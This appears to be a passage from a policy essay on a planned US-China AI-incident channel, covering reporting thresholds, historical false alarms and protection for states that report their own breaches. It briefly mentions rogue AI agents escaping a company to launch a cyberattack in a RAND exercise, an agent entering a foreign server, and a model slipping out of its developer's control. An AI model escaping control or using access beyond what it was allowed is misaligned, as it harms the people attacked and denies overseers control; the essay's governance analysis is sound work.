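The United States announced the planned AI-incident channel and dialogue with China on 25 September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments set the next exchange for November at the latest. The United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The different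 names may be only a matter of wording, but they leave open whether the two governments want to discuss the same danger.

A channel would help most with innocent events that look hostile. In another RAND exercise, participants playing senior American officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on the exercise, describes finding out who was responsible as a key need. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese company, an early call from Beijing could save days of guessing. B could also use a channel to explain a strange power reading before A's analysts settled on the worst interpretation.

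But the warning has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket that Russian radar operators took for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews. The other side also has to be willing to talk. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China refused.

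The US-China channel still has no agreed threshold for what to report, so it would be useful to set one at the November exchange. It would have to cover companies as well as governments, because a government can't report an incident that its companies haven't noticed. OpenAI, for example, took weeks to discover that its agent had entered an Australian server.

Even a prompt and detailed message may not convince the state that receives it. Patell and Guest call private assurances a standard case of cheap talk, because a government that plans to dominate others would offer the same ones. They still think regular contact has some value, because officials can notice when the other side stops believing them and can renew their assurances as leaders and circumstances change.

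Tying a channel to a trigger would also discourage the reports A would most want to receive. Suppose B discovers that one of its companies has exceeded the limit and is no longer sure it controls the model. If reporting the breach gives A permission to attack, B has good reason to keep quiet and try to fix the problem alone. A and B could agree that a state which reports its own breach, stops the run and admits inspectors will not face force for it. A dishonest government might then report one small run to gain protection for a larger one, so the protection should cover only what the inspectors are allowed to see.
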